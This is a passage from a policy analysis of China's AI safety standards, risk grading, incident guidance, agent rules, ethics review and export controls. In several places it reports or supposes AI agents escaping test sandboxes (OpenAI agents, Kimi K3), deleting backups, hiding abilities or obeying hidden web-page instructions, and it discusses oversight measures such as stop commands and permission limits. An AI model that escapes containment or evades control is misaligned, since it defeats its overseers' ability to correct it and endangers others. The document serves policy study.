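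Xi also called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Two months later, the fifth principle of Framework 3.0 listed the same four measures in the same order. TC260 had introduced the principle before the speech, but its current wording evidently follows Xi's. This gives officials a political reason to take the principle seriously but doesn't make it legally binding.

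Hong Yanqing, a legal expert and professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, had earlier considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in Framework 2.0. As quoted by Sheehan and Singer, Hong wrote that it had brought AI's "existential risks", including weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable behaviour, into policy considerations.

Other Chinese institutions have focused more on everyday problems. A 2025 report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, mainly covers practical measures for industry. In the preface, CAICT describes safety as a core that must be built into the "flywheel" of development so that the industry can grow sustainably.

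CAICT's own safety benchmark shows the same priorities. It included topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. But the results CAICT published in May 2025 covered only hallucination. All fifteen models in the hallucination tests cited in the report had rates above 10 percent.

Starting with hallucination makes sense because it affects every company that uses a chatbot today, and testers can count the errors. Resistance to human control was also much more speculative in early 2025 than after the incidents of 2026. But no one can use a benchmark as a warning about power-seeking if its owner doesn't publish those results.

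郑 gives the most developed argument for restraint. He separates questions of fact, risk and policy, which people often mix up. It is a fact that models have escaped from tests. How likely they are to do so in normal use, and how much damage they would cause, is a judgement about risk. Pausing research is a policy choice for governments, and the escapes alone do not justify it.

He also points to the cost of restricting AI, citing a World Trade Organization simulation in which AI raises world trade by 34 to 37 percent and world output by 12 to 13 percent by 2040 if countries close the digital gap and adopt suitable policies. These figures are relevant to a general halt, but they are little help in estimating the cost of testing the off switch on a few frontier models, which would be tiny by comparison.

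Some of the scepticism concerns the motives of American companies. 郑 finds it odd that the companies issuing the warnings keep building more powerful models, and suspects that talk of safety may also strengthen their competitive position. According to a Straits Times headline, the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal to slow AI down a "Cold War" tactic. But a warning can be true even if the company issuing it has selfish reasons, and the problem is not confined to American models. In August 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around a British government testing sandbox.

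Ma Xingjun doubts predictions of doom but strongly supports safety work. He told 张 that AI is essentially a tool and that talk of an AI apocalypse is exaggerated. But he also warned that without clear safety boundaries, AI could develop into powerful agents with few effective constraints. He wants developers to build safety into base model training from the start.

Ma also explained why the market may not provide enough of this work. Most safety research deals with the 9,999 cases in 10,000 that occur in normal use. The remaining case appears only in unusual conditions but could have severe consequences, and looking for it is expensive and may bring little commercial return. That is an argument for a public requirement, because the company doing the search bears all the cost while everyone shares the benefit.

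Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, which suggests that its language on loss of control was not meant mainly for foreign governments. TC260 released it during China's own cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first framework had already led to new Chinese standards. The frameworks also seem to address foreign readers, since TC260 publishes official English translations and, as Sheehan and Singer note, created Framework 1.0 partly to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative on AI.

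They also judged in October 2025 that China gave development more weight than risk, in both practice and rhetoric, and that its system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind the American one. The reported incidents and Xi's speech have since made loss of control harder for Chinese officials to dismiss. But even those who take it most seriously in the frameworks present safety as a condition for developing AI and do not propose to stop developing it.

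## How guidance is turned into standards, gradings and incident plans

The safety frameworks are not binding, but TC260 can turn their advice into standards that officials can hold companies to when they approve or inspect a service. TC260 took the labelling of AI-generated content through this whole process within a year of Framework 1.0. Its work on loss of control and weapons misuse has mostly not gone beyond plans, reports and drafts.

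### From a framework sentence to a requirement

The route has up to five stages, though TC260 can skip some of them:

1. A research report surveys the risks of a technology and suggests standards for it. TC260 describes these reports as technical reference for the people who write national standards.
2. A practice guide gives companies advice on a current problem. TC260's secretariat issues these guides itself, often in response to a recent event.
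3. TC260 recruits organisations to write a draft standard and publishes the draft for comment.
4. The Standardization Administration of China publishes the final text as a recommended standard (GB/T).
5. Regulators use the standard to judge whether a company has complied with a binding rule.

Companies face real pressure only at the last stage, when regulators use a recommended standard under binding rules, as they do with GB/T 45654-2025 in the filing procedure. China Briefing (2026) notes that regulators often do the same under other binding laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law.

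The early stages can go quickly. Sheehan and Singer report that TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading AI risks ten days after releasing Framework 2.0, and published the draft ten months after the invitation. They compare the framework with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, and expect China to turn its framework into binding standards and rules much faster.

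Outsiders cannot always follow the process. CSET (2025), the Georgetown centre that translates many of these standards, found that China's standards body had become less transparent and often delayed publishing texts.

### The 2025 plan and the new working group

In January 2025, TC260 published the draft AI Safety Standards System, a plan for carrying out Framework 1.0. It accepted comments until 21 February, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards.

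The plan covers 24 current and future standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that the plan includes approved and unfinished standards on the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and proposes new ones on loss of control, alignment, risk assessment, agents and safety guardrails. One proposal, a guide to building guardrails, was meant to address loss of control, but Concordia AI could not tell whether anyone was working on it.

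The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a parallel programme for industry standards, which rank below national ones. Its draft plan of March 2025 covered interpretability, risk classification and agent safety, and allowed two to three years for the work. DoNews reported that by October 2026 the ministry had sought comments on further projects, including AI safety governance and the security of the protocol that connects models to outside tools.

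On 20 March 2026 TC260 announced WG9, a working group solely for AI safety. A group that also handled quantum computing and other new technologies had previously done most of this work. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the vice-chairs come from CNCERT, the research institute CAICT, an institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre for security evaluation.

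Zhou told the first meeting that the group should anticipate frontier risks. The six priorities that TC260 published a few days later were more practical:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- human-like interactive services
- agent safety
- safety guardrails
- data security and personal information.

The priorities on grading, agents and guardrails could all help with catastrophic risk, depending on what the drafters include. But no priority is specifically about weapons or loss of control, although TC260 had planned a standard on loss of control 15 months earlier. As of spring 2026, TC260 had not updated the plan to reflect Framework 2.0.

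Much of the other work in 2026 dealt with particular industries. TC260 published draft practice guides for healthcare and education in June, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). In July it sought participants to draft documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. That month, after a WG9 meeting in Shanghai, Sina reported that AI safety standards for six sectors were about to go out for comment.

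These documents can still make a general principle more precise. Under the frameworks, people should keep the final decision, and the healthcare draft applies this to medicine by making physicians the decision-makers. A hospital can check whether a doctor approved a treatment, but this rule does not help a laboratory control an agent that is training the next model.

A separate set of ethics guidelines comes closer to addressing the broader danger. The April 2026 draft lists the weakening of human control among five main risks of AI applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026) notes that the guidelines are voluntary, but authorities may use them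 as a reference.

### How the risk grading works

The 2023 Measures allow a tier for highly capable models but do not create one. A grading system could give regulators that tier. Framework 1.0 contained only the idea of grading AI systems. In Framework 2.0, TC260 added three criteria: what people use the system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. These criteria place a system at one of five levels, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) translates as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. TC260 kept the three criteria in Framework 3.0, where the grade is supposed to determine the countermeasures.

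The draft standard of 15 July 2026 turns these criteria into a procedure for developers and operators of AI applications. China Briefing describes two steps.

The company first identifies the types of risk from three features of the application: the setting, such as finance or healthcare; the task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously; and the system's capability and autonomy. An appendix lists risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics.

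In the second step, the company assesses how likely each risk is and how severe the consequences would be. The draft also has five levels, from low to "extraordinarily major". The highest level that applies becomes the level of the whole application.

This rule is a big improvement on the averages in the filing test, because low ratings in four domains cannot hide a serious danger in the fifth. Suppose a company rates an application from 1 to 5 in each domain and gets 4 for cyber systems, 2 for information, 1 for the physical world, 2 for cognition and 2 for ethics. The average is 2.2, but the rule puts the application at level 4.

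#### One frontier model, three grades

Imagine a model that can find and exploit software flaws without human help. Its developer uses it in three applications:

| Application | What affects the grade | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's customer service chatbot, with no access to outside tools | The model has the skill to attack a network but no means of doing so | Low |
| A public agent with internet access and millions of users | Some users will be malicious, and the agent can act on their instructions | High |
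| An internal agent that writes code for the developer's next model | It has few users but broad access to the developer's systems | Depends on the assessor |

The model's capability is the same in all three cases. Under the draft, capability raises the grade only if the assessor concludes that it makes some harm more likely or more severe in a given application. The EU, by contrast, puts any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations in its special class, whatever its use.

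The Chinese approach makes sense for the chatbot, because a model without tools or network access can do much less damage. The internal agent is harder to grade. An assessor who thinks mainly about the number of users might choose a low level, while one who considers how OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment might choose the highest. The 2023 Measures exempt this agent, but the draft could apply to it, since it covers developers and operators of AI applications in general.

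Probability is also hard to estimate. Assessors have little data on pathogen attacks planned with a chatbot, so they could easily call the risk remote. If they then let the low probability outweigh the severity, they could give a possible catastrophe a moderate grade.

Grading applications also leaves out the model's weights. A developer that publishes them doesn't know what applications other people will build, and anyone who steals them can use them without an assessment. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, legal scholars at Tongji University, have proposed grading open-source models by their capability and by how far they can spread. Their top tier covers highly capable models that would pose serious threats in the hands of malicious actors. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that they also want a permanent centre to assess these models, because China lacks adequate ways of evaluating them and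 tracking where they go.

The grade would have few consequences at first. China Briefing suggests that regulators could later attach stricter filing, assessment or licensing duties to the higher levels, and advises companies to design their products for a particular level now. A company might do this by adding safeguards, such as human approval for dangerous actions. It might also describe a narrower purpose for the product than customers will have, which would lower the grade but leave the risk unchanged.

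The standard was still open for comment in August 2026. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on National Standard* (2026) both give 13 September 2027 as the deadline. The year may be a mistake for 2026, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, a common consultation period for Chinese national standards. If 2027 is correct, companies could wait well over a year more for a final version.

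### The incident response guide

TC260 published its practice guide on emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025, a week after Framework 2.0. According to *AI Safety in China #23*, the guide divides incidents into three classes:

- Content incidents involve illegal or harmful output. The examples include an AI system sharing techniques for hacking or stealing data.
- Data incidents include leaks, tampering and the poisoning of training data.
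- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model and overloading the service until it stops working.

The company then assigns one of four severity levels, based on the importance of the affected services or data, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data belongs to the second.

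The guide describes what to do before, during and after an incident. A company prepares by setting up a response team, holding drills and keeping its test questions up to date. It uses automatic alerts to monitor system traffic and the model's inputs, outputs and parameters. When an incident occurs, staff classify it, activate the plan, contain the damage and notify the regulator. Containment can mean suspending the service or retraining the model. Afterwards the company investigates and revises its plans.

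The hacking example is the only part of the guide that really addresses the frontier risks in the frameworks. The guide does not cover loss of control or any dangerous misuse besides hacking, such as help with biological weapons.

#### Two incidents the guide handles poorly

Suppose an agent escapes from a Chinese developer's test environment and reads another company's private files. The cyberattack class mainly covers attacks on an AI service, but here the AI system is the attacker. The developer could treat the event as a data incident, but if the agent read only a few unimportant files, the severity would be low, even though the event matters mainly because the developer lost control of its agent. The guide is also written for service providers, and this agent was not yet part of a service.

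Suppose a public chatbot gives someone useful advice on making a pathogen, but the person never acts on it. A company that grades this content incident only by the harm so far could put it at the lowest level. California's reporting law has a similar weakness with near misses. A better scale would also consider what could have happened and whether it could happen again.

The containment measures would work for both incidents, unless the company has published the model's weights.

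Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) treats the guide as a tool for content control, although it acknowledges that the guide also covers other risks. *AI Safety in China #23* is more optimistic, arguing that the procedures and reporting channels could later serve for frontier risks too. Both readings are reasonable. The categories come mostly from existing content and cybersecurity rules, but a company that has practised shutting down a service quickly will be better prepared for any emergency. Monitoring network traffic could also reveal an agent contacting systems it should not.

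The government has also been adding AI to its general emergency planning. According to Concordia AI, the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies.

### Agents: from warnings to a mandatory standard

Chinese standards contained little about AI agents until one called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China in early 2026. MIIT warned about some versions through its vulnerability database in February. In March, CNCERT warned about malicious plugins and about web pages with hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data. TC260 drafted a practice guide on installing, configuring, using and removing OpenClaw safely.

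TC260 then produced a more systematic, 90-page research report. According to AI Safety in China, the report examines how agents perceive, plan, remember and act, and identifies 11 security threats with countermeasures for each. It also proposes eight new standards, six of them priorities for the next one to two years. A basic security framework for agents comes first. The proposals also cover testing, connections between agents, cooperation among them, and the classification of agent applications.

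Two of these subjects matter especially for loss of control. A testing standard could require a developer to check whether an agent obeys a stop command or stays within its permissions. A standard on cooperation could cover agents that together get around a restriction each would have respected alone. But the report concentrates on near-term problems, so the drafters could easily write both standards without requiring tests for deliberate evasion.

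A national standard on connecting AI agents followed in June 2026. *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) describes a unified identity system for agents. Digital identities would help investigators find out which agent carried out an action, but an agent using stolen credentials would be harder to trace.

The most important step came in July, when the Standardization Administration of China approved a plan for a mandatory standard (GB), "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications". Companies would have to follow it even if no filing procedure required them to. The Cyberspace Administration of China is responsible for the standard, and China Mobile, CNCERT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute are leading the drafting.

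The official announcement says the danger has expanded from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take on their own. It mentions information leaks, uncontrolled permissions, misuse of tools and agents that depart from users' intentions. The drafters are supposed to turn general safety limits into requirements that testers can check. Those requirements would give regulators a legal basis for supervision and for decisions about market access.

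This standard is closer to a binding rule on loss of control than anything in the frameworks. For example, a requirement that an agent cannot change its own permissions would directly address part of the danger, and an inspector could test it. But the standard covers only agents offered to the public, so a developer's most capable internal agent would fall outside it, as it does the 2023 Measures. In July 2026 the standard was still only a project, so its text may be weaker or stronger than the announcement suggests.

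These documents don't all use "level" in the same sense. According to Xinhua, its website and CAICT published a guide in June 2026 that grades assistant agents from L1 to L5. An L1 agent has basic protection, while an L5 agent can withstand advanced, persistent attacks. A higher level therefore means stronger safeguards, whereas in TC260's draft standard it means greater danger. The guide also calls for some useful safeguards. Agents should carry out their tasks in a sandbox isolated from other systems, and a person should review high-risk operations. Assessors read documents and try to break into the system.

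### State-backed benchmarks

A standard on dangerous capabilities would need a reliable way to measure them. CAICT, part of MIIT, made the most ambitious attempt so far with its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 of 10 February 2026. It added a frontier safety category covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for settings such as energy, finance and transport.

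The published tests cover less than this. The first results of 2026 were about agents that run on users' own devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse to carry out unsafe or malicious tasks. This is useful to know because an agent that avoids harmful content may still delete someone's files when asked. But the results mainly measure whether agents comply with such requests. They don't show whether a model could run a whole cyberattack or help a novice make a weapon.

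CAICT's test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark. The institute also usually publishes results without naming the models, so customers and foreign governments cannot tell which did badly. Anonymous results may make companies more willing to take part, but they give each company less reason to fix a problem.

Another MIIT centre began recruiting companies and experts for a different benchmark in July 2026. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, as the filing standard does, so it probably uses the same list or a similar one. It will also test whether a model's safety barriers can be bypassed, which the filing standard's fixed question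 banks do less well. If the list is the same, though, testers will be looking for unacceptable answers rather than dangerous capabilities.

### Which documents were ready by December 2026

The known state of the main documents was as follows:

| Document | Latest known stage | What it offers on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Standards System | Draft, January 2025 | Plans for standards on loss of control and guardrails |
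| Emergency response guide | Published, September 2025 | A brief mention of hacking techniques |
| General guide to AI application security | Draft, January 2026 | A general basis for the sector guides |
| Research report on agents | Published, spring 2026 | Limits on autonomy and ways to intervene |
| Ethics guidelines | Draft in April 2026; China Briefing lists a guide from May | Weakening of human control as a named risk |
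| Healthcare and education guides | Drafts, June 2026 | Human decisions in particular settings |
| Standard on connecting agents | National standard, June 2026 | Identification of agents |
| Standard on grading AI applications | Draft, July 2026 | Capability as one of several factors |
| Mandatory standard on agent security | Approved for drafting, July 2026 | Possible binding limits on public agents |

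Only the standard on connecting agents had reached the fourth stage of the route, and it mainly covers identity and communication. None of these documents required a dangerous-capability test.

### Does guidance without legal force change what companies do?

Wen Yuheng, the law scholar who called Framework 3.0 a yardstick for regulators, argued in the interview republished by 华侨网 that companies which follow the guidance voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers. China Briefing adds that state-owned enterprises and regulated industries may demand compliance with the grading standard in their tenders before any law requires it. A developer would then have to meet the standard to sell to a state bank.

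These incentives work best for risks that the customer cares about. A bank will ask whether an agent can leak account data or make unauthorised payments. It has much less reason to pay to test whether the underlying model could help a stranger make a virus, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of the harm.

CSET is more doubtful about the effect of standards in general, and finds it unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the generative AI standards while rushing to develop new models. This doubt is much more convincing for advice that no official checks, which includes nearly everything on loss of control and weapons, than for the parts that officials check before a launch, since a company that ignores those can lose its filing.

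Sheehan and Singer cite the labelling standards in the January 2025 plan as evidence that framework advice can quickly become a requirement, and some of those standards were in effect within nine months. The plan's standards on loss of control did not advance nearly as fast. This is partly because an inspector can see whether a picture has a label, while experts still disagree about how to test a model that may hide its abilities. Labelling also served the regulators' established interest in controlling information.

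TC260 has made slow progress on catastrophic risk, but this does not show a lack of interest, because a committee that has to produce usable standards will naturally begin with leaks, permissions and hospital chatbots. Some of that work, especially on agents, is also a foundation for controlling more capable systems. Still, TC260's priorities determine what companies have to prepare for in the next year or two, which for now is mostly everyday problems in particular applications.

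A change in the filing system could give the agent standards the same practical force as the standard for chatbots. A new national informatization plan for 2026 to 2030 calls for better assessment and filing of agents, models that run on users' devices, and human-like services, the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu reported in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026. If the CAC creates a filing procedure for agents, officials will need criteria for judging the applications, and the agent standards could supply them. Whether the procedure covers dangerous capabilities would then depend on whether WG9 writes tests for them.

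## Binding rules and state powers added since 2023

Two of the rules that Chinese ministries have adopted or proposed since 2023 can apply to a model that the public never uses. The ethics review measures of April 2026 cover AI projects before they start, and the export controls proposed in October 2026 would cover certain models leaving the country. The ministries did not design either rule to stop training runs that might produce a dangerous model. To stop one, the government would have to rely on much broader security laws or informal pressure.

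### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

The legislature's standing committee amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. The new Article 20 directs the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision.

The article puts no duties on developers, so its main use is to support stricter rules later. A ministry writing such a rule could cite a statute that explicitly calls for AI risk assessment and supervision.

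The law's older duties have more effect on an unreleased model. They apply to "network operators", which include anyone who owns or manages a network, so a lab must protect the servers that hold its weights against intrusion and leaks. The amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures, such as those that disable the main functions of critical infrastructure, to 10 million yuan. These general rules against hacking do not require the lab to find out whether the model could help someone make a weapon, or whether an agent inside the network could break out of it.

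### Ethics review before a project starts

On 2 April 2026, the industry ministry (MIIT) and nine other institutions issued trial measures on AI ethics review. According to AI Safety in China, universities, research institutes and companies must set up AI ethics committees that review projects before they proceed. The draft had required a committee only "where conditions permit", but Article 9 of the final measures dropped that condition. An institution can also pay an outside service centre to do the review.

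The binding rules first apply when a lab plans to train a new model. If the model is for its own engineers, the lab is exempt from the 2023 Measures but must still submit the project to a committee.

Some high-risk projects need a further round of review by experts. China's general ethics rules for science, in force since December 2023, list three kinds of AI work that need it, and the draft of the AI measures repeated them:

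- human-machine systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks.

AI Safety in China describes the final measures as largely in line with the draft.

The list does not specifically mention training a frontier model, and no item depends on computing power or a general model's capabilities. A lab building such a model for a public chatbot would probably need expert review under the second item because of the chatbot's audience. An agent that runs a chemical plant falls under the third item. It is less clear whether that item covers an agent that writes code for the lab's next model, because a reviewer may not consider a software company's own servers a setting with safety risks.

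A model for designing viruses fits none of the three categories. The general rules separately list research that creates new species with major effects on human health or the environment, so experts might have to review the laboratory work even if nobody outside the company had reviewed the model.

The committee also reviews the plan before the model exists, so it cannot test the model, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. The general rules call for follow-up reviews, normally at least once a year, but a lab can train and replace a frontier model in less time.

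The committee also belongs to the institution whose project it is judging. Article 11's conflict-of-interest rule only prevents a service centre from carrying out both the first review and the expert review of the same project. It does not stop a company's managers from sitting on the committee that approves the company's most important product.

The effect on frontier developers now depends largely on technical standards that the research institute CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write. These would cover ethics risk assessment, review procedures and the skills reviewers need, and CAICT may also run a service centre itself. If one of the standards included dangerous-capability tests during training among the things committees should ask for, the tests would cover in-house models without a new law. A standard mainly about bias and privacy would add paperwork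 for frontier developers but do little to address catastrophic risk.

### The agent guidelines of May 2026

The agent guidelines, which the CAC issued jointly with other bodies, describe control over an AI system more concretely than the 2023 Measures do. The Straits Times reports that developers are to improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

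If an agent starts deleting a company's backups, the developer can discover this only with a record of the agent's actions and an alarm that goes off in time. Intervention means a person can correct the agent while it works, and blocking means the next deletion fails even if the agent keeps trying. Recovery requires a copy of the files stored where the agent cannot reach it. A developer could rehearse all of this before launch.

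The user is also supposed to have the final say over what the agent does autonomously. This is less useful when the user is the danger, because a user who wants to attack a hospital, for example, would approve the agent's actions.

The guidelines do not bind companies in the way the 2023 Measures do. Chinese ministries issue binding rules as "measures" or "provisions". Under the Administrative Penalty Law, lower-ranking documents such as guidelines cannot create penalties. To fine a developer whose agent has no working block, a regulator therefore needs another legal basis, such as a breach of the Cybersecurity Law. Even if the guidelines cover agents that a lab uses only internally, regulators could not punish the lab under them.

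The CAC and four other agencies issued binding measures on human-like companion services on 10 April, and these took effect on 15 July 2026. Some commentary mistakenly gives that as the date the guidelines became enforceable. The measures cover only services that offer continuous emotional interaction, and they exempt productivity assistants.

The companion measures also show how a duty of human control can be weakened before it becomes binding law. The December 2025 draft required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user was thinking about suicide. The final Article 13 instead requires "necessary intervention measures" and notifying a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China explains that the final version removed requirements that companies would have found hard to carry out at scale. Companies could make the same objection to a binding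 rule requiring a person to approve an agent's important actions, since a popular agent may take millions of them a day.

### The export controls of autumn 2026

On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. They invited comments on the draft until 15 November (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026).

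The draft contains something the other Chinese instruments lack, a numerical threshold for advanced models. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists the conditions. The main ones for AI are:

| Technology | Condition | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Core technology of large models | Any one of: at least 10²⁶ operations of computing; at least 2 trillion parameters; capability among the world's top ten | Licence |
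| Models trained on China's "important data" | Any size | Licence |
| Models trained on China's "core data", a more sensitive class | Any size | Ban |
| Agents | Any one of several, such as planning chains of at least 20 steps, coordinating at least 60 agents, or using at least 200 outside tools, each with set success rates | Licence |
| Agents of that standard built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | High performance | Ban |

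The draft would also ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence for AI-assisted discovery of software flaws.

The computing threshold is the same as California's. The parameter threshold also covers some models that fall below the computing threshold. Many large models use only a small part of their parameters at a time, and by a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Training a model with 2 trillion parameters, of which only 50 billion are active for each token, on 30 trillion tokens would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. That is less than a tenth of the computing threshold and below the European one, but the model would still need a licence because of its size.

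荣 names three Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten.

A model can drop out of the top ten without becoming less capable, because the ranking changes as competitors improve. The levels in DeepSeek's release policy change in the same way. A relative ranking suits a rule meant to protect a technological lead, and the commerce ministry said it would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced.

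#### What companies must do now

The catalogue was still a draft in October, but a registration duty took effect on the day of the announcement and lasts until the final catalogue applies. A company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or passes under foreign control. The commerce ministry can also issue notices requiring registration in other cases.

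The registration form records the exporter, the recipient, the technology's destination and intended use, and the value of the deal. It does not require safety tests, and the announcement does not require approval before export. Companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to journalists in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

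The duty to register can cover an unreleased model. A lab that licensed one to a partner in Singapore would have to register, although the 2023 Measures would not apply. The export rules would not apply if the lab kept it on its own servers in China, however dangerous the model was.

#### What the rules leave out

The ministry considers restricted technology exported when it moves from China to another country. Foreign customers can keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces because the models stay on the company's servers. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as an export, but lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud, receive an automatic licence.

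This distinction makes some sense for misuse, because a company keeps its outside safeguards only while the model runs on its own servers.

The treatment of open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because open release spreads the weights most widely but faces some of the lightest controls. The rules don't cover technology that is already public. For later releases, 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers can get automatic licences, and Xinhua quotes the ministry as saying it aims to let companies export almost as soon as they apply.

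A ban on exporting malware technology could still limit some open releases, because automatic licences apply to restricted exports but not banned ones. The ban would probably cover a model built to produce malware. It is much less clear whether it covers a general programming model that can also write malware, and a frontier lab is more likely to build that kind of model.

*谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天, 2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered after the announcement and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The commentary appeared on 22 October, less than a week after the duty to register began, so registration cannot have delayed them for long.

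#### Safety or technological advantage

The commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the AI controls. Its spokesperson said that some of these technologies could be used to attack critical infrastructure and would threaten security if non-state actors or malicious entities obtained them. The controls should also help keep AI under human control. The ministry also proposed banning exports of certain technology for working with disease-causing microbes, citing public health and biosecurity.

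Much of the list, including chip design, fast connections for computing clusters, and models trained on sensitive Chinese data, has little to do with either danger. Before the draft appeared, an expert in DigiChina's *Forum* asked whether talk of export controls came from real concern about alignment or from Beijing's growing worry about losing know-how. The draft better supports the second explanation. A rule aimed mainly at dangerous models would require an assessment of a model's capabilities before export, and would restrict publishing its weights more strictly than selling its source code to one company.

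The thresholds could still help with safety later. Officials now have to decide which models exceed 10²⁶ operations and which agents can carry out long plans, and these are largely the models that most need testing for dangerous capabilities.

### Can the state delay or stop a frontier model?

The answer depends on what the developer is trying to do with the model:

| Developer's plan | Formal control | Main weakness |
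|---|---|---|
| Train it and use it internally | Ethics committee, with expert review for listed projects | The developer runs the committee |
| Launch it as a public chatbot | The CAC can refuse the filing, or suspend the service later | Officials mainly test content |
| Publish the weights | Registration; an automatic licence under the draft | Little reason to refuse |
| Install it on a foreign customer's computers | A licence under the draft | Only for restricted models |
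| Sell the company to a foreign buyer | Security review of the investment | Concerns ownership, not the model's behaviour |

Article 59 of the 2015 National Security Law also gives the state a much broader power to conduct security reviews of key technologies, network products and services, and "other major matters" that may affect national security. This would probably give officials a legal basis to intervene if they believed a lab was about to train a model that could attack the power grid.

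This power is not a substitute for a frontier AI rule, because Article 59 does not specify which models need review, what tests to run or what result would be unacceptable. Officials would also have to know about the model, and no rule requires a lab to tell them when an internal test goes badly.

#### The order against the sale of Manus

China's clearest recent use of formal power against an AI company was to ban a takeover. Manus developed its AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in mid-2025. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks, and in April 2026 the office for security reviews of foreign investment banned the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, according to 荣. Manus confirmed in August that the deal was over.

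The order shows that the state can act against an AI company that has moved its headquarters abroad. But officials objected to who would own the technology, and the order did not limit what Manus's agent could do. Manus returned to operating as an independent company.

#### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

The best-documented delay of a Chinese frontier model was its developer's decision. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. At first only trusted partners could use it, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

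Z.ai had reason to be careful. Its own figures, reproduced in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), show that the model was much better than its predecessor at exploiting flaws. Its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench and from 29 to 105 on the two-hour version of ExploitGym, though it still trailed the best closed models. The improvement in finding flaws was modest, from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym.

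*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no Chinese lab that had previously cited safety in public as a reason to delay releasing weights. It also lists the protections Z.ai added: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training comes with the downloaded weights.

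The company used the two weeks for a fuller security assessment, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The licence also requires a security review, but only when an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion wants to offer the model to others as a service.

The delay gave the trusted partners two weeks to look for flaws in their own systems before attackers had the model. That is a short time, since a hospital or utility may need months to repair old software. The main achievement was that a Chinese developer treated publication as a separate decision from the launch.

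Z.ai could have made that decision either way without asking a regulator. Under the October draft, a release like this one would probably have needed an automatic licence, because the model was close to the best in the world and good at finding software flaws.

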